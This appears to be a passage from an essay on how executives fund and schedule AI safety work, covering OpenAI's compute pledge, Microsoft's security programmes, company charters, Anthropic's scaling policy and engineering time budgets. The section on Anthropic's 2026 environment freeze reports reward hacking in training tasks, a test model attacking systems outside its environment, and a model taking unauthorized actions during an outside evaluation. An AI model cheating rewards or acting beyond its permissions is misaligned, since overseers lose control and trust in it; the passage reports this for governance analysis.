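Senators then asked in the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* what the company was doing to dedicate the 20% and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it gave to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised in reply to keep allocating 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces a subsequent post in which Altman presented the commitment as the one from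 the previous July.

That wording, however, changed the commitment. The pledge was now for 20% of the company's computing resources, with no mention of what it had secured by July 2023, so it would be more expensive. It would also be easier to meet in one respect, because the purpose was now safety-related research in general and work on current products could count. An outsider also can't tell from a promise to continue how much the company has spent so far.

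daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, gives a second-hand figure of 1–2% of compute for the team's share. The meaning of that figure depends on the base, the total compute used to calculate it. In the invented example, a company that kept the pledge exactly would also have spent 2% of its total. Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 base, so their account is better evidence that the team received far less than was pledged.

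A pledge that avoided these disputes would state an amount in chip-hours for each quarter and list the work that counts towards it. It would also name the executive who may refuse a request and someone outside the budget process to report how much the team used. OpenAI's leaders might have offered less than 20% on those terms, but a safety team would probably do better with a smaller amount that it could actually get.

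### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's leaders tied some of their own pay to security. In November 2023 the company launched the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of all its products and internal systems, not only AI. Microsoft expanded it in May 2024, a month after a US government review found the company's security culture inadequate. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if new features had to wait. The memo was only a statement, but because it ranked security above new features, an engineer could quote it to a manager who wanted the feature first.

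Microsoft also announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress in June 2024 that from the next financial year, cybersecurity would decide a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's annual bonus. That is probably a small share of their total pay. If, hypothetically, individual performance decided 30% of the bonus, security would decide 10% of it, and most of the top executives' pay comes in shares rather than the bonus.

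For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked Microsoft's board to reduce his cash bonus to reflect his responsibility for security. The board paid him about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have received, but his total pay still rose by about 63%, to around $79 million, because of his share awards. Outsiders know these figures because Microsoft has to publish them. They had no similar way to check OpenAI's computing budget.

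Microsoft said in its September 2024 progress report that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. That would be about 15% of its roughly 228,000 employees at the time. But the figure adds together parts of many people's time, and it may include engineers who already worked on security before the initiative began. The extra cost could therefore be far lower than the cost of 34,000 additional engineers.

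In its April 2025 report, Microsoft judged five of its 28 objectives nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. It did not claim as much for the remaining 12, which a company that only wanted good publicity might have left out. Microsoft still chose the objectives and graded its own work. Another report followed in November 2025, so outsiders can at least compare the reports and ask what happened to an objective.

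### Whether executives have to believe in safety

Executives may not need to believe in safety if a law or a large customer can force their company to act. This objection is partly right. Executives buy in by giving something up, so a chief executive who funds a test only because she fears a fine has still bought in, and her evaluators can use the money whatever her motives.

An executive who acts only under pressure has a reason to do the least that will satisfy whoever is applying the pressure. Deng and colleagues warn about "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the committees and documents that a regulator expects without changing its practices. They draw on Lauren Edelman's research on how American firms responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague, so firms set up personnel procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of diligence even where treatment of employees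 had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed a similar pattern in privacy law, and Deng and colleagues suspect that it has begun in responsible AI.

Better rules could make symbolic compliance harder. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified, rather than complete a fixed template. A company that launched a product with a known problem would then have to explain why. But the regulator would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad explanation.

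According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The campaign group considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI can't reinterpret this commitment as freely as it could its 2023 pledge, because it made the commitment to officials who can object. However, the concession doesn't commit OpenAI to a specific amount of money, staff or delay, and nobody can observe what a director considers when voting.

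Outside pressure can replace leaders' conviction where outsiders can inspect the result, such as whether a system explains its decisions to paying customers. It is a poor substitute where they can't see the quality of the work, as in red-teaming. Employees are best placed to judge that quality. Two studies in the review proposed giving them a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, which would let regulators learn about work they can't inspect themselves. It remains unsettled who would run this channel and how it would protect the people who use it.

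## Writing shared principles that teams can apply

Executives who have decided what they will give up for safety still have to tell the rest of the company, in terms that employees can apply without asking them. They usually do this in a charter. A manager with an unfinished test and a launch on Friday can then look up whether her leaders would rather delay the launch or go ahead without finishing the test.

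She can do so only if the charter ranks the company's aims. Nadella's memo at Microsoft put security above new features, but many charters only list what the company values. Staff then rank these values themselves, and their rankings differ. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners which parts of responsible AI mattered most. Privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two surveys and below reliability and safety in the other two.

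A charter can also give departments a common vocabulary. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, lawyers and designers struggled to turn policy into instructions an engineer could follow, and engineers struggled to explain test results to managers and compliance staff. But people can use the same word to mean different things. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Their institutions gave them different ideas of what counts as harm. An investigator looks for evidence to support a prosecution, while a support organisation puts the safety and care of victims first. Some systems search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whether someone sees a false match as a tolerable error or an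 injury to somebody depends on which of these outlooks they hold.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a shared commitment doesn't necessarily produce a shared understanding of what to do. Their fourteen interviews in an unusual field can't establish how common this is in AI companies, but the same problem seems likely wherever a charter forbids "harm" without giving examples.

Finally, a charter gives staff grounds to ask for a delay. Without one, an engineer who wants three more days because she feels uneasy is asking her manager for a favour. If she can point to a rule that the chief executive signed, the manager has to explain why if he refuses. This works only when the rule is specific enough to apply to her case and both of them expect the executives to stand by it.

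### One principle at Microsoft, from sentence to schedule

More than 100 of the 161 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues report that guidance on responsible AI was too abstract for real development work. Microsoft (2022) tried to solve this problem in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its product teams. The company already had six principles but acknowledged that teams needed concrete guidance on what these meant. It set goals under each principle and numbered requirements under most goals.

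The table covers the first goal of reliability and safety, one of the six principles. The right-hand column applies that goal to the invented email assistant due to launch on a Friday, and the figures in that column are also invented.

| Step | What Microsoft required in 2022 | What the email team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reliability and safety | The same |
| Goal | Find the conditions in which the system should work reliably and safely, fix problems and inform customers | The assistant sends a suitable reply to the right person |
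| Requirement | Define safe behaviour, an acceptable error rate and an acceptable range for each important operating condition | At most 1 reply in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, for emails in English of up to 2,000 words |
| Evidence | A written evaluation plan and written results from before release | Results from 50,000 test emails, some of them containing hidden instructions |
| Owner | The product team does the work, and reviewers chosen through its part of the company's compliance process approve the impact assessment | The engineering manager and two named reviewers |
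| Schedule | Impact assessment while the team defines the product, approval before development starts, evaluation before release, and a fresh review every year and before each new release stage | Dates for all of these in the project plan |

Microsoft's impact assessment is a form on which a team lists the people a system might affect in each intended use, with the possible benefits and harms to each. Reviewers must approve the form before development starts, so the team has to consider risks such as hidden instructions in emails months before the launch.

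Microsoft turned the principle into tasks but left much to judgement. The team proposes its own acceptable error rate, so a team in a hurry can choose a lenient one unless a reviewer objects. If the system misses the target and the team can't fix it, the team must reconsider what the system is for and update the documentation. The email team, for example, could keep the summaries and drop the replies. Under several other goals, a team that misses its target agrees a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until it can close it. None of these rules requires the launch to wait, so whoever approves the release must still decide whether a bad result should delay it.

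Microsoft requires every team to show that its system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve, and reports using this goal to examine all systems said to infer people's emotions. If evidence later refutes a claimed use, the team must fix the problem, discontinue the system, or stop advertising that use and warn current customers. Asking a team for evidence that emotion recognition works is easier than settling whether it is "responsible".

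Detailed rules go out of date, however. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the whole Standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the new version separates core requirements, which apply to every model, platform or application, from scenario requirements for particular cases such as AI agents. The company can now rewrite the rules for agents without changing the rest. It also reports reviewing nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Teams are clearly using the process, but the count doesn't show how many reviews changed a product.

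### An experiment with a code of ethics

Much of what companies do with a charter is ask people to read it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code is enough to change those decisions. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

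Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others learned that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. Everyone then went through 11 short cases in random order. The researchers had based most of the cases on dilemmas that developers posted online. The cases covered topics such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. For each case, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

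The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. In one case, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. In another, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a developer had to choose whether to build software that cheats a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to build it, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group.

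Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, at least among the students. The researchers tracked whether students opened the code or stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds. The result was the same without the two students who did neither.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the case about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 59% without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 6 points lower with the code to about 31 points higher. An improvement of 15 points would be useful to a company, and this experiment could easily have missed it. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies outside software development in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

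The experiment also tested only what a detailed code adds to a general statement of ethics, because the control group had read that the company held strong ethical standards. Participants reported what they would do, with no manager waiting and no bonus at stake. The code came from a profession rather than from an employer who could reward people for following it.

McNamara and colleagues mention that a code can also give employees a reason to decline an unethical request. Their experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it had to refuse a boss, but it may be the main value of a charter. Volkswagen's engineers had objected to the cheating software, and their managers went ahead anyway. The engineers seem to have known what was wrong with it, so a written statement of ethics would have taught them little.

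One finding suggests that principles are better taught with real examples. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so these students may have been better informed or more careful to begin with. Still, an example of what happened to another company is easy to add to a charter. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) recommends that engineers deliberate about the ethics of their work rather than rely on codes. It also points out that some questions, such as whether to build a product at all, are not for developers to settle. A charter therefore needs to assign those questions to people who can decide them.

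### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI was worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

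The clause ranks safety above competition by promising to help a competitor win, which few companies have ever done, and it gives a probability and a time period for when the promise applies. But OpenAI named nobody to estimate the probability or to judge whether a competitor was value-aligned, and it left the details to agreements in each case. Leaders who did not want to stop competing could always judge the other project insufficiently careful. In the next part of the Charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating safety would not be enough. An engineer who wanted more time for a test could cite the Charter's worry about racing, but her manager could use this commitment to refuse.

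In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, critics of OpenAI's later conversion into a more conventional business cited the Charter as putting the charitable mission above competitive and financial goals.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise to stop and assist. The news site index.vn called this a reversal and inferred that the company would now put staying competitive first if it had to. *Their principles*, a critical blog post, counted 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 text and two in the new one. OpenAI presented the new document partly as expanding its practice of releasing systems in stages, so that society can deal with each level of capability in turn. It also acknowledged that it had become a much larger force in the world. These are reasons to write new principles, but they don't explain why a larger company should no longer step aside for a safer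 one.

OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the old promise either. The Charter was still on its website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain appears to count the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. Employees therefore have one document with the clause and one without it, and no rule for deciding which prevails.

OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the company's yearly filings and found that in 2024 it had cut several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2016 and 2017 filings, reprinted by Fortune (2026), had included the aim of helping the world build safe AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune that without an explicit reference to safety, it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. The change weakens the attorneys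 general's requirement that directors consider only the mission in decisions about safety, because a director could argue that a fast release also benefits humanity. OpenAI would probably reply that benefit includes safety. It has since written that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", but in a separate account of its commitments, not in the mission statement.

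### Google's AI Principles

Google wrote its AI principles because its employees protested against a military contract. In 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter opposing Project Maven, which helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles. They included four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

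The ban on weapons is the sort of rule that staff can use. There are borderline cases, but an engineer working on a targeting system would know without weighing anything that the ban applies to her. She could refuse the work and cite the company's own words.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In the revised principles, it promised to develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change in a post on the company's website, describing a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security.

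Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of many people inside and outside the company, and that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Even if the executives' argument about democracies is sound, the change makes it harder for their staff to object. An engineer with an objection now has to win an argument about national security first, and under a balancing test she will probably not be the person who estimates the benefits and risks.

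### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections as its models reached more dangerous levels of capability, and to pause training if it could not put those protections in place in time. This promise was more practical than OpenAI's because it depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards rather than on a competitor's character.

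The third version took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

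That argument has some merit, since a pause by one company out of several would probably delay dangerous systems very little. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had competitors. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and the new condition releases the company in that situation. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a different worry in *Time*: that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

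In place of the pledge, Anthropic relies more on publicity. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic says many of the goals require people to work together across reporting lines, and it hopes that announcing them will act as a "forcing function". For example, by January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for sabotage or theft. A security team can't do this alone, because researchers and engineers have to change how they work. All full-time employees can read the full roadmap, including the parts Anthropic removes from the public version, so they can show a colleague in another department that the company has set the date.

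Anthropic believes its earlier policy coordinated departments well, and it cites the protections it built for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. But a late department could delay a model under that policy, while under the roadmap it can only embarrass the company. Publicity may be enough to coordinate departments, but the old policy's success is weak evidence that it is.

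The company also keeps a log of changes, which had 12 entries by 19 October 2026. It finished one goal, an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. On each of 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system did at least as well as the best entry from outside researchers. In May, Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more general security improvements. In October it retired its main alignment goal, partly because a special check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

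None of these explanations mentions competitors, and an employee can judge whether each one makes sense. However, Anthropic grades itself, and some goals are nearly impossible to miss. For example, by 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one. The proposal matters more than the goal's loose wording suggests, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. It now argues that a pause works only if everyone joins, and if that is right, it needs governments to bring one about.

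### Wording, authorship and amendment

General wording lasts longer. Microsoft has kept the same six principles since before generative AI but has rewritten the requirements beneath them several times. However, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns in its preamble that "without the details, the aspirations can become high sounding but empty", and that details without aspirations can become legalistic. A sensible arrangement is probably a short charter that ranks the aims and rarely changes, with a separate set of requirements that changes whenever the technology does. Specific rules belong in the charter when the company wants to make them hard to abandon, as with Google's ban on weapons, which lasted nearly seven years.

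Who writes a rule affects whether it fits the work. Only executives have the authority to rank the company's aims, and a small group of them can do it. But they are badly placed to write the requirements, because they don't know where a test would fit in a team's week. For the 2022 Standard, Microsoft used a working group from several disciplines alongside its Office of Responsible AI. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version. Deng and colleagues describe a similar approach in research. Of the 161 studies, 19 proposed tools for a particular kind of product or stage of work, many of them designed with practitioners. In one study, developers and compliance specialists helped design an impact assessment form, which users praised for being practical and meeting the requirements of EU law.

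Praise for a form is weaker evidence than a count of the teams that completed it properly. Even a wide group of employees may not represent people outside the company. In one survey that Deng and colleagues cite, the American public rated transparency, accountability and privacy as more important than AI practitioners did. If a company wants its charter to protect people outside it, some of those people should see the draft.

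Who can amend a charter matters at least as much as who writes it. A rule that the chief executive can change alone doesn't bind the chief executive, who is the person most likely to want an exception. Anthropic has required its board to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company. That procedure didn't prevent the removal of the pause pledge, and wasn't meant to, but it did require people other than the managers to agree. OpenAI's case suggests that a new statement of principles should also make clear which parts of the old one it replaces.

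Employees will draw conclusions from an amendment, whatever the official explanation. In Zohar's research, workers judge management by how it handles conflicts between safety and other goals, and changing a charter under competitive pressure is a very public example of such a conflict. Employees would naturally conclude that the remaining rules will also last only until they hurt the business. An engineer who believes this has less reason to risk her standing with her manager by defending one of them. The factory studies did not examine amended policies, so this is an inference, but it follows closely from what they found.

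If executives have already decided that they would not keep a promise, though, leaving it in the charter misleads the staff who plan around it, as OpenAI's researchers may have planned around computing power that did not come. With an honest amendment, staff at least know what to expect. A company can claim to have changed its mind if it changes a rule between releases, gives its reasons and lets staff object beforehand. If it changes the rule while a finished model is waiting for review under it, few of its engineers will believe that its reasons led to the change.

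## Giving teams time to learn and do the safety work

Following a rule takes work time, even when the rule is clear and the chief executive intends to keep it. Microsoft's 2022 Standard called for product teams to produce an impact assessment, an evaluation plan and written results, which takes engineers away from building the product. Executives decide whether the schedule has room for both. Time is therefore one of the first things a team gets from executives' commitment, and it is easier to measure than most of the others.

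### What practitioners say about time and training

Most AI practitioners who have taken part in studies say they lack time both to learn safety work and to do it. Many studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, with specialists in design and policy especially scarce. Even managers who do responsible AI work themselves often give new posts to product and model development. Staff compensate by working beyond their formal roles, which the studies widely cite as a cause of burnout. Some practitioners said colleagues avoid the work altogether and choose projects with better resources.

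Two of the reviewed studies, by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), identify unreasonable deadlines as a key obstacle. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness testing from universities and industry. They found that business constraints lead people to "satisfice", or settle for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one. No company can run every possible test, so satisficing isn't always a failure. It becomes one when a team chooses which tests to drop based on the launch date, regardless of which risks are most serious.

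More time would not help much without training, because teams can spend as long on bad tests as on good ones. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

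*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) examines how people learn to do responsible AI work, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had developed training for practitioners. Most had learned at work, and many had taught themselves from whatever they could find, including research papers and posts by people they followed on social media. They worried about whether this material was reliable. Even a company's own courses could be hard to find, because new employees might not know to look under "responsible AI".

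The people who wrote the training were short of time too. Several felt pressure to keep it "lightweight", for example by making it a five-minute video or an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour. Some had lost their teaching role in a reorganisation or seen colleagues laid off. One recalled that employees at her company said they knew it had AI principles, but couldn't name or explain any of them.

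We can't tell from the interviews how much an extra week would help, since almost anyone asked about an important part of their job will say they need more time for it. Madaio and colleagues also recruited partly through their own professional networks. Deng and colleagues cite a study that offers a little evidence that employer support helps. In it, Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employers explicitly supported learning and the use of testing tools. But employers who support learning may also differ from others in other ways.

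### Microsoft stops work on Windows

A stand-down is a period in which normal development stops so that staff can train, review or repair. The best-known example in software began with a memo Bill Gates sent to Microsoft's employees in January 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread through the company's products in 2001. Gates called the new priority Trustworthy Computing. When the company had to choose between new features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

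In February, Microsoft stopped feature development on Windows. More than 8,500 engineers took training in writing secure code, then searched the existing code for weaknesses. They also built threat models, structured descriptions of how an attacker might get into a system. Gates later said that the engineers found half of all the bugs through threat modeling.

That July he told customers that the company had expected the stand-down to last 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. In an email the following January he said it had lasted ten weeks, perhaps because he counted the training separately. The cost works out at about $12,000 per engineer, which seems low for two months of pay and overheads, so the figure may leave some of the cost out. It also can't include whatever Microsoft lost by delaying Windows Server 2003.

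Microsoft ran similar pushes on other products, then turned the work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. In 2004 it made this routine mandatory for products that were used by businesses, handled personal data or connected to the internet. Engineers had to take security training every year. Each product team got an adviser from a central security group, wrote threat models during design, checked its code with automated tools, and went through a final security review before release. Each product also still had a small stand-down, in the form of a short security push late in development.

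Lipner and Howard, two of the Microsoft staff behind the lifecycle, compared Windows Server 2003 with Windows 2000, which came out before the memo. Over comparable periods after release, Microsoft issued 24 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows Server 2003 and 62 for Windows 2000. Microsoft later reported a similar improvement for Windows Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole lifecycle. It counted 66 disclosed vulnerabilities in Vista's first year and 119 in Windows XP's.

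These differences are large, but they come from Microsoft's own counts. Microsoft decided how many flaws to group into one bulletin, and outside researchers may not have searched each version equally hard. Windows Server 2003 also shipped with more features switched off by default. Security staff would fairly credit that to the stand-down, but it means the fall in bulletins doesn't measure how well the engineers reviewed code. The review also missed flaws, including one in Windows Server 2003 that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003, four months after the release.

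The case is still good evidence that an executive can get time for safety work on a scale that teams could not, since no group of Windows engineers could have stopped the regular work of 8,500 people. The routine that followed probably mattered more than the two months, because it reached products and employees that came after 2002, though Microsoft did not sustain this standard indefinitely.

### Anthropic freezes its training environments

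Anthropic stopped a narrower set of activities in 2026, when it was training models on more and more reinforcement learning environments. These are automatically scored practice tasks. A model learns by trying to score well, so a faulty task can teach it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag.

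In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating.

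Anthropic describes a second effort, also begun in early April, in which its security team directed a company-wide push to strengthen defences. This work took precedence over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved from training to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria make a team's return depend on results, so an optimistic estimate of the time needed, like Gates's 30 days, doesn't end the work early.

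Press reports differ on the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also dates the engineers' move from April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, which covers the company's response to incidents it disclosed in July, describes the move as still under way at the end of August. Anthropic's dates are probably right because it knows when it moved its own staff. But it published them after the incidents, when it had a reason to show it had acted beforehand.

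The reports also conflate the earlier pause with a separate, later one. After the July disclosures, Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built real-time monitoring, and suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Nolan dates two incidents to late July, including one during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic says the institute reported that incident on 4 August.

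Anthropic suspects that its spring work prevented worse incidents. Its partial evidence comes from an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment, while the company's released models behaved far less badly. This result supports the view that faulty environments are dangerous and is a good reason to spend a month repairing them, but it doesn't measure how many faults the month removed. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

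Anthropic writes that the spring effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and the incidents the company disclosed in July happened in one of those. Staff told to stop and fix problems will fix the ones someone has listed. The company hasn't published what either stoppage cost, and it is the only source for most of these details.

The initiative seems to have come from specialists on the security team rather than the chief executive. But a security team can't override research and reassign product engineers unless the company's leaders allow it, so the work still seems to have depended on leaders backing their staff.

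### What the work costs a team of 40

Few teams will ever go through a company-wide stand-down, so most need to know how much of an ordinary year safety work takes. For example, a team of 40 engineers who each work 220 days a year has 8,800 engineer-days. Each engineer gets 16 hours, or two days, of safety training a year. The team makes 12 releases a year, and each needs 25 engineer-days of assessment, such as five people working for a week. These figures are all invented, and a real team should use its own.

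| | 12 releases | 24 releases | 24 releases, 6 of them high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days |
| Assessment | 300 days (12 × 25) | 600 days (24 × 25) | 240 days (6 × 25 + 18 × 5) |
| Total | 380 days | 680 days | 320 days |
| Share of capacity | 4.3% | 7.7% | 3.6% |

At 12 releases, safety work takes 4.3% of the team's time, or a little under half a day every two weeks for each engineer. An executive who says the team can't spare this time is putting other work first. If the team doubles its releases, the share rises to 7.7%, which is less than double because training takes the same amount of time. In the last column, the team gives the full assessment only to six high-risk releases and spends five days on each of the others, which brings the share below the original 4.3%.

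The average is misleading if few engineers know how to carry out an assessment. Suppose that only five of the 40 do. They have 1,100 days a year between them, and assessing their colleagues' products would take 27% of that time for 12 releases and 55% for 24. The team as a whole would still have plenty of time for the work. Training more assessors would therefore help more than a general instruction to make time for safety.

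The calculation also leaves out repairs. If half of the 24 assessments reveal a problem that takes ten engineer-days to fix, repairs add 120 engineer-days, or 1.4% of capacity. If the plan includes time for assessments but not for repairs, the team has a reason to hope for good results.

### When AI writes the code

The same team could realistically make twice as many releases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

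The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer.

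The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. On that scale, the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were doing more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the pull requests.

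It is less clear that this did any harm. He and colleagues found that developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, and were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss security flaws, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have used AI for its safer changes. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools.

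The picture is less dramatic in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code projects for AI research and development. A typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell from about 50% to below 30% among people the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once. Heavy automation seems to reduce human review more than occasional use of an AI assistant does.

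Neither study measured safety assessment, which is different from code review, but assessment also depends on a few skilled people whose time doesn't grow when engineers get faster tools. If the invented team doubled its releases and kept the same 300 days for assessment, each release would get 12.5 days instead of 25, without anyone having decided to halve the time. An executive who sets an output target therefore needs to set a review target at the same time, as He and colleagues recommend. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer.

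In the same study, the change linked to the date of the announcement was small, around 10%, and most of the gain came over months, as developers practiced with the tools. This suggests that an order from the top has a limited effect on its own. A company would probably need similar patience with safety skills, since a memo can free up hours immediately, but people still have to learn how to use them.

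### Stand-downs and standing allowances

A month's stand-down would take about 800 engineer-days, or 9% of the invented team's year. That is roughly as much time as two years of training and assessment would take at 12 releases a year. A stand-down lets staff rebuild a system that everybody uses, because nobody is changing it in the meantime. This is hard to do in a few hours a week. Anthropic's freeze had this advantage. A stand-down also makes it clear to the whole company that safety has come before production, because the product team is idle.

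Companies tend to call stand-downs when a problem is already serious. Microsoft's stand-down followed a year of damaging worms, and Anthropic's came when its checks were falling behind. Once work resumes, new code and new employees arrive, and the training starts to go out of date.

A standing allowance of time, a fixed share of every week or release plan, lets teams deal with problems while they are small. But a manager can take the time back without telling anyone, for example to finish a late feature. The allowance is more secure if the plan lists the specific tasks and who will do them. Deng and colleagues found studies in which the quality of safety documentation had become part of some practitioners' performance targets, which gives them a personal reason to defend the hours.

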